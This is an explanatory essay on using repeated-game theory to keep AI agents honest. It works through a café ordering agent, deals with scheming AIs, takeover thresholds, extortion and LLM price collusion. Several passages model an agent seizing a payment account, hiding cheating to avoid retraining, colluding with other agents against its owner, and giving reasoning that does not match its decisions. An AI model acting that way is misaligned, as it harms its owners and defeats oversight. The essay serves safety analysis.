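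The café owner's threat is harder to make credible, because the only punishment in the trust game is to take the work back, which loses the owner a point a week. A refund can solve this. Suppose that after finding the padded holiday order, the owner takes the work back for one week and returns it only if the firm repays the $200. The owner now has a reason to insist, because forgiving the firm would mean giving up $200. The firm has a reason to pay, because the business it recovers is worth $570. Cheating then costs the firm 0.95 × ($200 + $30) = $218.50, slightly more than it gained. If the owner catches fewer than about 92% of padded orders, the owner has to ask for more than a refund.

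Renegotiation limits cooperation more in some other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that sell the same product and can undercut each other's prices. However patient the firms are, they can share the full monopoly profit in a renegotiation-proof equilibrium only if each gets at least about 32% of it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives renegotiation. Such games are exceptions. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repairs it with slightly more demanding conditions. The mistake doesn't affect the calculation for the two agents above, because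 that calculation checks each incentive directly.

### When the owner cannot afford to leave

An owner who depends on the agent may put up with a good deal of cheating. Suppose leaving costs the owner K points once, for finding another supplier of agents, rebuilding the order records and retraining staff. At δ = 0.95, that is equivalent to 0.05K a week. After leaving, the owner does the ordering alone and gets 1 a week. If the agent cheats in a share c of weeks, staying gives the owner an average of 2(1 − c), so the owner prefers to stay as long as

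2(1 − c) ≥ 1 − 0.05K

| Cost of leaving, K | Share of weeks in which the owner would tolerate cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% |

With a switching cost of 20 points, equal to twenty weeks of the benefit from an honest agent, the owner would tolerate being cheated every week. The owner could still threaten to leave over the first overcharge, but a firm that knows these numbers may not believe the threat.

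Deterrence also depends on how much the agent's firm loses when a client leaves. If the firm can place the agent elsewhere for almost the same income, it can wait for the client to give in. A client that would lose more than the firm by leaving is therefore poorly placed to deter cheating, even if it detects every overcharge.

The owner can make the agent easier to replace before anything goes wrong. A second agent could handle a small share of the orders, preferably one that runs on a different model, since a replacement built on the same model may cheat in the same way. Staff could do the ordering themselves for one week every few months, and the contract could require the firm to hand over the records in a format other agents can read.

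### What an AI agent stands to lose

A punishment deters an agent only if it reduces something the agent is trying to achieve. The usual penalties differ in this respect.

| Penalty | Deters an agent that | Has little effect on an agent that |
|---|---|---|
| Less work | pursues its firm's income | cares only about the current task |
| Retraining | wants to keep its present goals | does not care what its later versions pursue |
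| Replacement | wants to achieve something later | expects replacement whatever it does |

If the agent gives the loss a weight w between 0 and 1, the future loss of 19 in the running example becomes 19w. Honesty is then better for the agent than defection only if w is at least 5.3%. If w is 0, the loss does not deter the agent at any discount factor.

Retraining can also stop an agent from cheating by changing its behaviour directly, without deterring it. But the threat of retraining gives an agent that wants to keep its goals a reason to hide its cheating. A developer that relies on this threat may therefore make cheating harder to detect.

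Replacement is a weak threat to an agent that is likely to be replaced anyway. Suppose an agent has patience 0.95 and a 90% chance of being shut down each week, even if it is honest. Its δ is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so it would lose only about 0.1 points by being replaced, a tenth of what it gains by cheating. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue similarly in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the threat of legal penalties adds no deterrence for an AI system whose goals conflict with its owner's, because the system already expects its owner to turn it off or reprogram it.

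It may not even be clear who bears the punishment. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which the research organisation Forethought drafted for AI companies, leaves open whether the relevant individual is a model's weights, one instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. Withdrawing work from one instance does not punish the agent if it identifies with the weights and a thousand other instances are still running.

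The owner doesn't have to determine what the agent really wants. For a deal with an AI system, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires only that the system behave better when people offer the deal and respond to whether they keep it. The same standard works for punishments. It allows for an agent with inconsistent goals, which might respond to the threat of lost work when it places orders but ignore that threat when it writes reports.

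### Opportunities that outweigh the relationship

Even an agent that bears the whole loss will cheat if the gain is large enough. In the running example at δ = 0.95, the limit is a gain 19 times the ordinary temptation. More patience raises the limit, but at any fixed δ a large enough gain will exceed it.

The economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied this problem in cartels in 1986. When demand is unusually high, a member gains more by undercutting the others, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. The cartel can hold together by charging less during the boom, which gives up some profit but makes undercutting less tempting.

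The café owner can similarly hand over less when more is at stake. Suppose an order for new espresso machines would give the agent a temptation of 25, and its gain is proportional to the size of the order. Handing over three-quarters of the order reduces the temptation to 18.75. The owner could also split the purchase into five orders, each with a temptation of 5, and check each invoice before releasing the next order. But if the checks take longer than the orders, the agent can pad all five before the owner sees a result, and the temptation is 25 again.

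An agent may be able to gain more by defecting than its usual orders suggest. If it spends $800 a week but can move $20,000 from the account, it could gain up to $20,000 by defecting and lose only $570 in future business. A spending limit is likely to work better here than any threat to end the contract.

### Defection that removes the punisher

Patience no longer deters defection when the agent can escape punishment. Suppose the agent earns 2 a week if it stays honest, but it can try to take control of the payment account and shut the owner out. If it succeeds, it earns 10 a week forever. If it fails, the owner dismisses it and it earns 1 a week forever.

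A very patient agent cares only about these long-run payoffs, because whatever it gets in the week of the attempt hardly matters. If its chance of success is s, it makes the attempt when

10s + 1(1 − s) > 2

That is true whenever s is above 1/9, or about 11%. For a less patient agent, the payoff in the week of the attempt also matters. The table gives the chance of success above which the attempt benefits the agent, first if the agent also earns the usual 3 points from cheating that week, and then if it earns nothing.

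| δ | Attempt earns 3 in the first week | Attempt earns 0 in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| 0.99 | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Close to 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |

If an attempt to take control earns something immediately, patience makes the agent a little safer, but only up to the limit of 1/9. If the attempt requires a sacrifice first, patience makes the agent more dangerous, because a patient agent is more willing to make that sacrifice.

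For a very patient agent, the general threshold is

s > (R − P)/(W − P)

where W is what it earns each week after succeeding. If W were 100 instead of 10, a chance of about 1% would be enough. If failure left the agent with 0 instead of 1, it would need a 20% chance. If honesty earned it 5 a week instead of 2, it would need 44%.

The owner can most easily reduce s. The bank can require a second person to approve large transfers and any change in who controls the account, and the owner can store the order log where the agent can't edit it. Detecting failed attempts also matters, because an agent that can fail unnoticed can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each week, it would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

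The courts also protect the cafés, because they could order the firm to give the account back. The same calculation is much more worrying with an AI system that might also be able to overpower or evade the courts.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, study this case for AI systems that are misaligned (they pursue goals people don't want) and "moderately powerful" (they could defeat humanity but could also lose). People can attack such a system by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The system can attack by permanently disempowering people. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

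Giving AI systems some protection, such as a right not to be deleted, can make obeying better for them than fighting back, but this solution is fragile. Salib and Goldstein show that it can work with their first set of numbers. If people can still make the system work for them but must treat it better, the system might get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting back, and people would get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the system at least 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. The system also has reason to doubt that people will keep their word, because every improvement in its treatment leaves them with less.

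The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. Each deal is small and benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future deals.

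In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade earns both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. This holds only for extremely patient players. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/0.05 = 60 points. Trade beats the attack only if δ is above 0.9994, which for weekly trades means discounting the future by no more than about 3% a year. They describe their numbers as schematic, but any prize that is very large compared with a single trade causes the same problem.

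The model also treats the 5,000 points as a fixed prize. If a successful attack instead brings a permanent income, as in the payment account example, the agent has to weigh trade against all of that income. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI system might be richer with human trading partners than without them, even if it could do every job better. They compare it to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost work, so she gains by paying an accountant $300.

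This comparison shows why trading with people could be better for an AI system than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than taking what they own. For that, Salib and Goldstein rely on the destruction that conflict would cause. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. But the acceptable split depends on each side's chance of winning. With a 90% chance, the AI system could expect 72% from fighting, so by the same logic people would have to leave it more than 72%.

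Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Neither study involved a group that could copy itself or quickly become much more powerful than its trading partners.

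### Deals with AI systems that are still weak

People could also make deals with AI systems before those systems have much chance of winning a conflict. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose deals with "early schemers", misaligned systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system might sabotage safety research throughout its use without being caught. Under a deal, it would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report security weaknesses. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that represents the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the system had kept the deal.

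An early schemer might accept an offer because its alternatives are poor. A more capable model will soon replace it, and that model may not share its goals. In the earlier example, a system with a 1% chance of success can expect only 1.09 a week from trying to take control, so an offer of 2 is generous.

The system also has to believe the offer. Suppose it thinks there is a probability c that people will pay, and that it will otherwise get 1 a week. The smallest promise that a very patient system would accept is then

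1 + 9s/c

| Chance that an attempt succeeds, s | Certain to be paid | 50% likely to be paid | 10% likely to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.9 |
| 11.1% | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 10 | 46 |

A weak system would accept a modest promise even if it mostly distrusted the people making it. If a system had an even chance of success and thought the promise had a 50% chance of being kept, the promise would have to match everything it could win. Some systems might settle for less. Stastny and colleagues note that many possible goals are easy to satisfy, for instance if the system wants a fixed amount of something and has little use for more. If such a system valued an income of 10 at only 4, an even chance of success would be worth 2.5 to it instead of 5.5.

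AI systems have good reasons to distrust such offers. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden points out that people control much of what these systems see and remember, and routinely test them in made-up situations. An offer of payment for confessing to misalignment could be one more test. Finnveden makes three proposals:

- Companies should not deceive AI systems about deals, which includes not running experiments with fake offers.
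- Companies should choose an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that they use only with true statements, and block outside users from entering it.
- Companies should compensate AI systems that lose out by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

Forethought's draft turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers. A compliance officer would review every use each quarter and publish a report, and the company would save the weights of every deployed model so that it could compensate the model later. The company would also have to give up some experiments that put models in invented situations, though researchers learn a lot from them.

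Compensation also has limits. *Being honest with AIs* notes that an AI company probably couldn't fully repay a system for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company has no authority to promise the resources of future generations. The paper recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as paying a system for evidence of its own misalignment. Those deals don't depend on anyone keeping a promise for decades.

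Long-term deals also face the problem of a known last round. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes agreements under which AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and receive compensation afterwards if they complied. Because compensation comes after the term, the system still has something to lose by defecting in the last week.

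### When the balance of power shifts

The main objection to all these bargains is that they last only while neither side can gain by breaking them. Suppose an AI system's chance of taking control starts at 1% and doubles every year. If honesty earns it 2 a week, a very patient system that looks only at its current chance will keep the bargain for three years. In the fourth year its chance reaches 16%, which is above the 1/9 threshold for breaking the bargain to be worthwhile, so it breaks it. If people raised its honest earnings to 5, it would keep the bargain for two more years, until its chance reached 64%. A system that foresaw its own growth could wait for better odds.

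*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this objection to a young AI system that people could still shut down. The system might promise people a wonderful future in return for being allowed to grow. Once it had grown, it would have no need to keep the promise, and it probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake.

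The bargain can fail even before the balance of power shifts. If people expect the system to betray them in the fourth year, they have a reason to shut it down in the third, and a system that expects this has a reason to act in the second. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They argue that trade avoids the trap because both sides gain from it. Trade gives both sides more to lose from an early attack, but it offers people little protection if they are sure to lose everything later.

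Contract and property rights could even speed up the shift, since a system with its own money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that withholding rights is no safer. In their model, a moderately powerful system without rights attacks anyway, a weaker one remains under control with or without rights, and an overwhelmingly powerful one has no reason to bargain. This reply depends on people telling the three kinds apart, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it will be hard to know when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive. Giving rights to a system that people could have kept under control for many more years might make it dangerous.

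They propose two ways of keeping the balance. One is to attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight for AI systems. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped the system gain power, because the immediate harm might be zero. The other is to strengthen human defences, which don't have to be perfect. An off switch that works half the time would cut a system's chance of success from 20% to 10%, just below the threshold of 1/9. A device that crippled advanced chip production after a takeover would reduce what the winner gains. Halving W from 10 to 5 would raise the threshold from 1/9 to 1/4.

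Stastny and colleagues avoid much of the problem by dealing only with systems that are still weak. Once such a system has revealed its misalignment and the security weaknesses it knows about, it can't take that information back. It also has a continuing interest in people staying in control, because they hold its payment. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if capabilities improve very quickly, there may be little time between when developers can control their systems without deals and when no affordable deal is enough.

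The objection would not apply to a system that kept its promises even when it could safely break them. *Honorable AI* outlines a plan that depends on finding or building such a system. The system would be a commitment type, so its honesty would not depend on repeated dealings. People would still have to identify it before it became powerful, and a record of keeping small promises would not be enough to do that.

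## Check which equilibrium the agents reach and who pays for it

Even if the buyer's and supplier's agents are patient, see each other's actions and cannot escape punishment, they may still cheat each other every week, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. The folk theorem allows honest trade between patient agents but doesn't predict it. It also allows many outcomes between honest trade and constant cheating. For example, the agents might trade honestly every second week, or the buyer's agent might always pay and get bad goods two weeks in seven.

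### How much trust cooperation requires

Two agents that have never traded can't know which equilibrium the other expects. Suppose each chooses between grim trigger and defecting every week. At δ = 0.95, the buyer's agent can expect these totals:

| | Supplier's agent plays grim trigger | Supplier's agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent plays grim trigger | 40 | 19 |
| Buyer's agent always defects | 22 | 20 |

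The buyer's agent gains 18 points from playing grim trigger if its partner also cooperates and loses 1 point if its partner doesn't. So grim trigger is worth trying if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 1 in 19, or about 5.3%.

Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. For any payoffs, this requires

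R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ)

The term δP/(1 − δ) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)

In the running example, the threshold for δ is (3 + 1 − 0 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 2/3, though cooperation is possible once δ reaches 1/2. At a δ of 0.6, honest trade is an equilibrium, but an agent should try it only if it is at least 67% sure that its partner will trade honestly too.

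The calculation for grim trigger left out the payoff S, but S matters here because an agent that trusts the wrong partner receives it. If S fell from 0 to −7, cooperation would still be possible from 1/2 upwards, but risk-dominant only from 0.9.

### What people do in the laboratory

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the games had a fixed chance of continuing after each round, and people played several games in a row with different partners. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

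| Condition | Cooperation where it holds | Cooperation where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 49% | 14% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 56% | 16% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as when they played only once. When it was risk-dominant, the average cooperation rate rose to 63% by the fifteenth game, but many people still defected. Cooperation became common only when it was worthwhile even for a player with very little confidence that the partner would cooperate.

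Some of the experiments used payoffs equivalent to those of the running example. In these, 40% of people cooperated when δ was 0.75, and 70% did when it was 0.9. Another experiment with a δ of 0.75 used equivalent payoffs except that S was −7, and none of its 20 participants cooperated. Steady cooperation was an equilibrium in all three cases.

Experience with other partners also mattered. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating with a new partner if the previous one had started that way. A few early defections could therefore push a whole group of traders towards the bad equilibrium.

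These figures may not carry over to AI agents, since Tewolde and colleagues found that changing δ did not affect how much language models cooperated with a repeated partner. But in the calculation, trying honest trade with a stranger at δ = 0.95 risks 1 point and could gain 18, so the owner should instruct the agent to start honestly and to tell the supplier's agent that it will.

### Extortion

An agent can also be honest every week and still reach an outcome that is bad for its owner. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that give one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other player does.

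With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates always gives up 1 point and gives its partner 2. Suppose the supplier's agent looks only at the previous week. If the buyer's agent paid, it ships good goods with a probability of 5/7, and if the buyer's agent didn't pay, it ships bad ones. Leaving out discounting, as Press and Dyson do, each payment then has these effects:

- The buyer's agent gives up 1 point and gets back 5/7 × 2, or about 1.43 points, so it gains 0.43.
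- The supplier's agent receives 2 points and gives up 5/7 of a point on average, so it gains 1.29, three times as much.

The buyer's agent can vary when and how often it pays, but it can't change this ratio. If it never pays, both agents average 1 a week. If it always pays, it averages 1.43 and the supplier's agent averages 2.29. A buyer's agent that maximizes only its own earnings should therefore pay every week, even though it gets bad goods in two weeks out of seven.

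In general, an extortionate strategy enforces the relation

extortioner's average − P = χ × (partner's average − P)

where χ, the extortion factor, is 3 in this example. The supplier's agent can raise χ by returning less cooperation.

| Chance of good goods after a payment | Extortion factor | Supplier's average if the buyer always pays | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit for tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
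| 71% | 3 | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | no limit | 2.5 | 1 |

At 50%, the buyer's agent no longer gains by paying, which limits how much an extortioner can demand. A longer memory doesn't help the victim. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same average scores as some strategy that uses only the last round.

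The buyer's agent can still refuse to cooperate. Each payment it withholds costs the supplier's agent three times as much as it costs the buyer's agent. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But refusing helps only if the supplier's agent responds by lowering its demand. If that agent is a fixed program that nobody is watching, the buyer's agent loses money by refusing and gets nothing in return.

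### When one side adapts and the other does not

Extortion does poorly in a population where players copy whoever earns most. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often, and two extortioners soon stop cooperating and earn only the mutual defection payoff. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) simulated this process and found that evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, extortioners helped to break up groups of constant defectors, and more cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners.

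The result changes when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues found that the side that adapted more slowly gained the advantage. In one simulation of host species and the organisms living inside them, the slower hosts received more than 90% of the surplus on average.

The cafés' agent could be on the losing side of such a relationship. Suppose its developer retrains it every month to earn more, while the supplier runs the same extortionate program all year. Each update that makes it more likely to pay also raises its earnings, so the training gradually teaches it to give in. Language models can also exploit an opponent that is still learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents trained to influence such an opponent steered it towards outcomes that maximised their own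 payoffs, including in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The remedy is for the buyer's agent to keep its strategy fixed and let the supplier's agent adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identify "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns the most by settling for an equal split. Generous tit for tat is one of them. If the buyer's agent forgives one defection in three, a supplier's agent that always returns cooperation averages 2 a week, while one that does so only 5/7 of the time averages 1.82. The buyer's agent averages 1.27 while it holds out, less than the 1.43 it would get by giving in, so its owner has to accept a temporary loss.

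People often resist extortion even when this lowers their own earnings. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. The students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% of the time with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

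People don't always resist extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew they faced a computer and had long enough to learn cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, so the extortionate ones earned more. Extortion can also succeed when one player has more power. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger players earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 if they were not, while their weaker partners got 16.1 instead of 22.1. An AI agent that is told to maximise its earnings and knows its partner is a program will probably act more like the people who gave in.

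### Cooperation at other people's expense

Suppose two suppliers' agents compete to sell coffee to the cafés. If both keep the price high, each earns 2 a week. If one undercuts, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both cut their prices, each earns 1. These payoffs are the same as in the running example, so the agents can keep the price high in the same way that traders are kept honest. They need a δ of at least 1/2 and a believable threat to cut prices after any undercutting.

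The cafés pay for this cooperation, but the calculation leaves out their losses. Most of what supports honest trade also supports a cartel. Published prices help the suppliers detect undercutting, and permanent names and long records help them punish it.

More sellers make collusion harder. Suppose n sellers offer the same product and share the profit equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. Collusion is possible if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. As with honest trade, sellers who meet the threshold may still fail to collude.

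### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their work as the start of the research that led to tests of language models. In Calvano's study, simulated firms repeatedly set prices for competing products using Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation. Given enough time, the programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raise prices again over several rounds. However, they needed long and expensive training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

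Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next decision. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that its competitor was an AI system. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

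The researchers tested two prompts 21 times each. In one, they repeated that profit was the main goal, and in the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price if the firms meet only once. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly level, which would maximise the firms' combined profit. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds for a product that costs 1 to make.

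| Setting | Average price |
|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 |
| GPT-4, similar prompt that also prefers early profits | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 |

When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, its prices and profits were both about 22% above the competitive level, so two years of progress had not removed the problem. In 2025 they had found the same problem, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

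Plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of the cause. The researchers reset earlier runs to a chosen round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average. When the replacement was about undercutting, the price fell by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions.

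The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the profit prompt, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower. Such a small response would hardly deter a rational competitor, so the agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that neither would have started.

Telling an agent to prefer early profits made no difference to the price in these experiments, although it should make collusion harder. The agents even wrote about price wars more often than they did with a similar prompt without this instruction. An owner can't assume that a reworded prompt will have the effect the theory predicts, or that the agent will describe its own tendencies correctly. ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

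### When collusion breaks down and when it spreads

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture. Patient language-model agents also settled on prices above the competitive level, but short-sighted ones priced competitively, and the results changed steadily with the discount factor the researchers specified. Going from two sellers to five delayed collusion and made it less stable. Language models facing Q-learning programs reached no lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, because the programs could not interpret the models' attempts to coordinate. Collusion is therefore most worrying in markets where every seller uses a similar model.

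Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell. They divided the products between them, so each faced less competition.

Communication makes collusion easier. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews an experiment in which AI sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Fish and colleagues note that models in one of Andon Labs' vending simulations also used messages to collude.

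Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. In one comparison described in the same review, the most collusive model's written reasoning openly included an intention to cooperate, but that reasoning did not reflect how the model made its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. The cafés would learn more by comparing the prices they pay with the suppliers' costs.

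### Name the party the agent should be honest with

The two agents that trade for the cafés could also cooperate against the owner. Suppose the supplier's agent adds $40 to every weekly invoice and passes half of it to the firm behind the ordering agent. Each side gains $20 a week as long as both keep quiet. The invoices match what the cafés paid, and neither agent cheats the other. The longer the two expect to trade, the more each would lose by exposing the arrangement. More generally, AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly may cooperate against the people who oversee them.

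An evaluator who concludes that repeated dealings will keep an agent honest therefore has to say with whom. That party's later decisions must affect something the agent cares about, and it must be able to find out about a defection and punish it. The supplier's agent meets these conditions with the ordering agent, because it inspects the payments and can stop shipping. The owner meets them only if someone independent of both agents checks the prices. Customers who pay more for coffee because two suppliers collude may never learn why, so the suppliers have little to fear from them.

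A party outside the game can sometimes intervene. For example, the owner could ask both suppliers for sealed bids once every 14 weeks instead of buying at a new price each week. A supplier that undercuts the other then wins 14 weeks of business before the other can respond. The discount factor between rounds is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, which is just below the threshold of 1/2, so the suppliers can no longer sustain the high price. Deliveries can stay weekly, with a right to cancel over bad goods, so the winner still has a reason to ship what it promised. But if the suppliers also compete for other clients every week, they can punish undercutting there, and the owner would need those clients to change how they buy too.

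## Test the agent before relying on the argument

The checks so far estimate what an agent would gain or lose by cheating. They predict its behavior only if the agent acts on those gains and losses, which language models do inconsistently. Before relying on the threat of lost business, the café owner should test the agent in situations where it would gain from cheating and in others where it would lose, and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

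### Change one condition at a time

A simulated ordering job with the payoffs of the running example is enough for a first test. The instructions should state what the simulated owner does after discovering an overcharge, such as never using the agent again. Otherwise, an agent may cheat only because it expects the owner to forgive it.

Every version starts with a 95% chance of another week, no fixed end, certain detection and a record that follows the agent. The tester then changes one of these conditions at a time.

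| Condition | Honesty pays | Cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another week | 95% | 30% |
| Ending | No fixed end | The agent knows that this week is the last |
| Chance that the owner detects an overcharge | 50% | 1% |
| Identity | The record follows the agent | The agent can return next week under a new name |

An agent that cheats when cheating earns it more and is otherwise honest is responding to its incentives, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Payne and Alloui-Cros shortened its matches. The formulas apply to such an agent, and the owner can keep it honest by keeping the incentives in place. If the agent cheats in every version of the test, the threat of lost business doesn't deter it. If it is always honest, either it would be honest without the incentives or it is responding to signs that it is being tested.

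The tester can also estimate the agent's patience by raising the chance of another week in small steps. If the agent becomes honest at 50%, it gives next week's payoff full weight. If it becomes honest only at 70%, its patience is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.7 is roughly the threshold of 1/2.

Some agents may react to a word such as "audit" without working out how much they could lose from one. To check for this, the tester can set the chance of another week to 60% and compare certain detection with a 50% chance of detection. Honesty is the better choice in the first version, because 60% is above the threshold of 50%. Cheating is better in the second, where the threshold rises to 66.7%. The two prompts differ by a single number, so an agent that switches from honesty to cheating has probably done the calculation.

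One run of each version proves little. Twenty runs of each can distinguish an agent that cheats 20% of the time from one that cheats 80% of the time, but reliably telling 40% from 60% takes about 95 runs of each. An agent that never cheats in 50 runs could still have a true cheating rate of almost 6%.

Tewolde and colleagues took several precautions in *CoopEval* that a tester can copy. They left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. They also fixed every match at 15 rounds instead of using random lengths, and weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it.

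However, they tested δ in the prisoner's dilemma only at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These values are all above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3, so the test could not show whether the models respond to δ. The test needs at least one value below 1/2.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also compared repetition with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game, in every possible match-up, under these arrangements:

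- Repetition: players kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players met new partners every round and saw how each had recently behaved. In a fuller version, they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan.
- Contracts: players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

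The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated market in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
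| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

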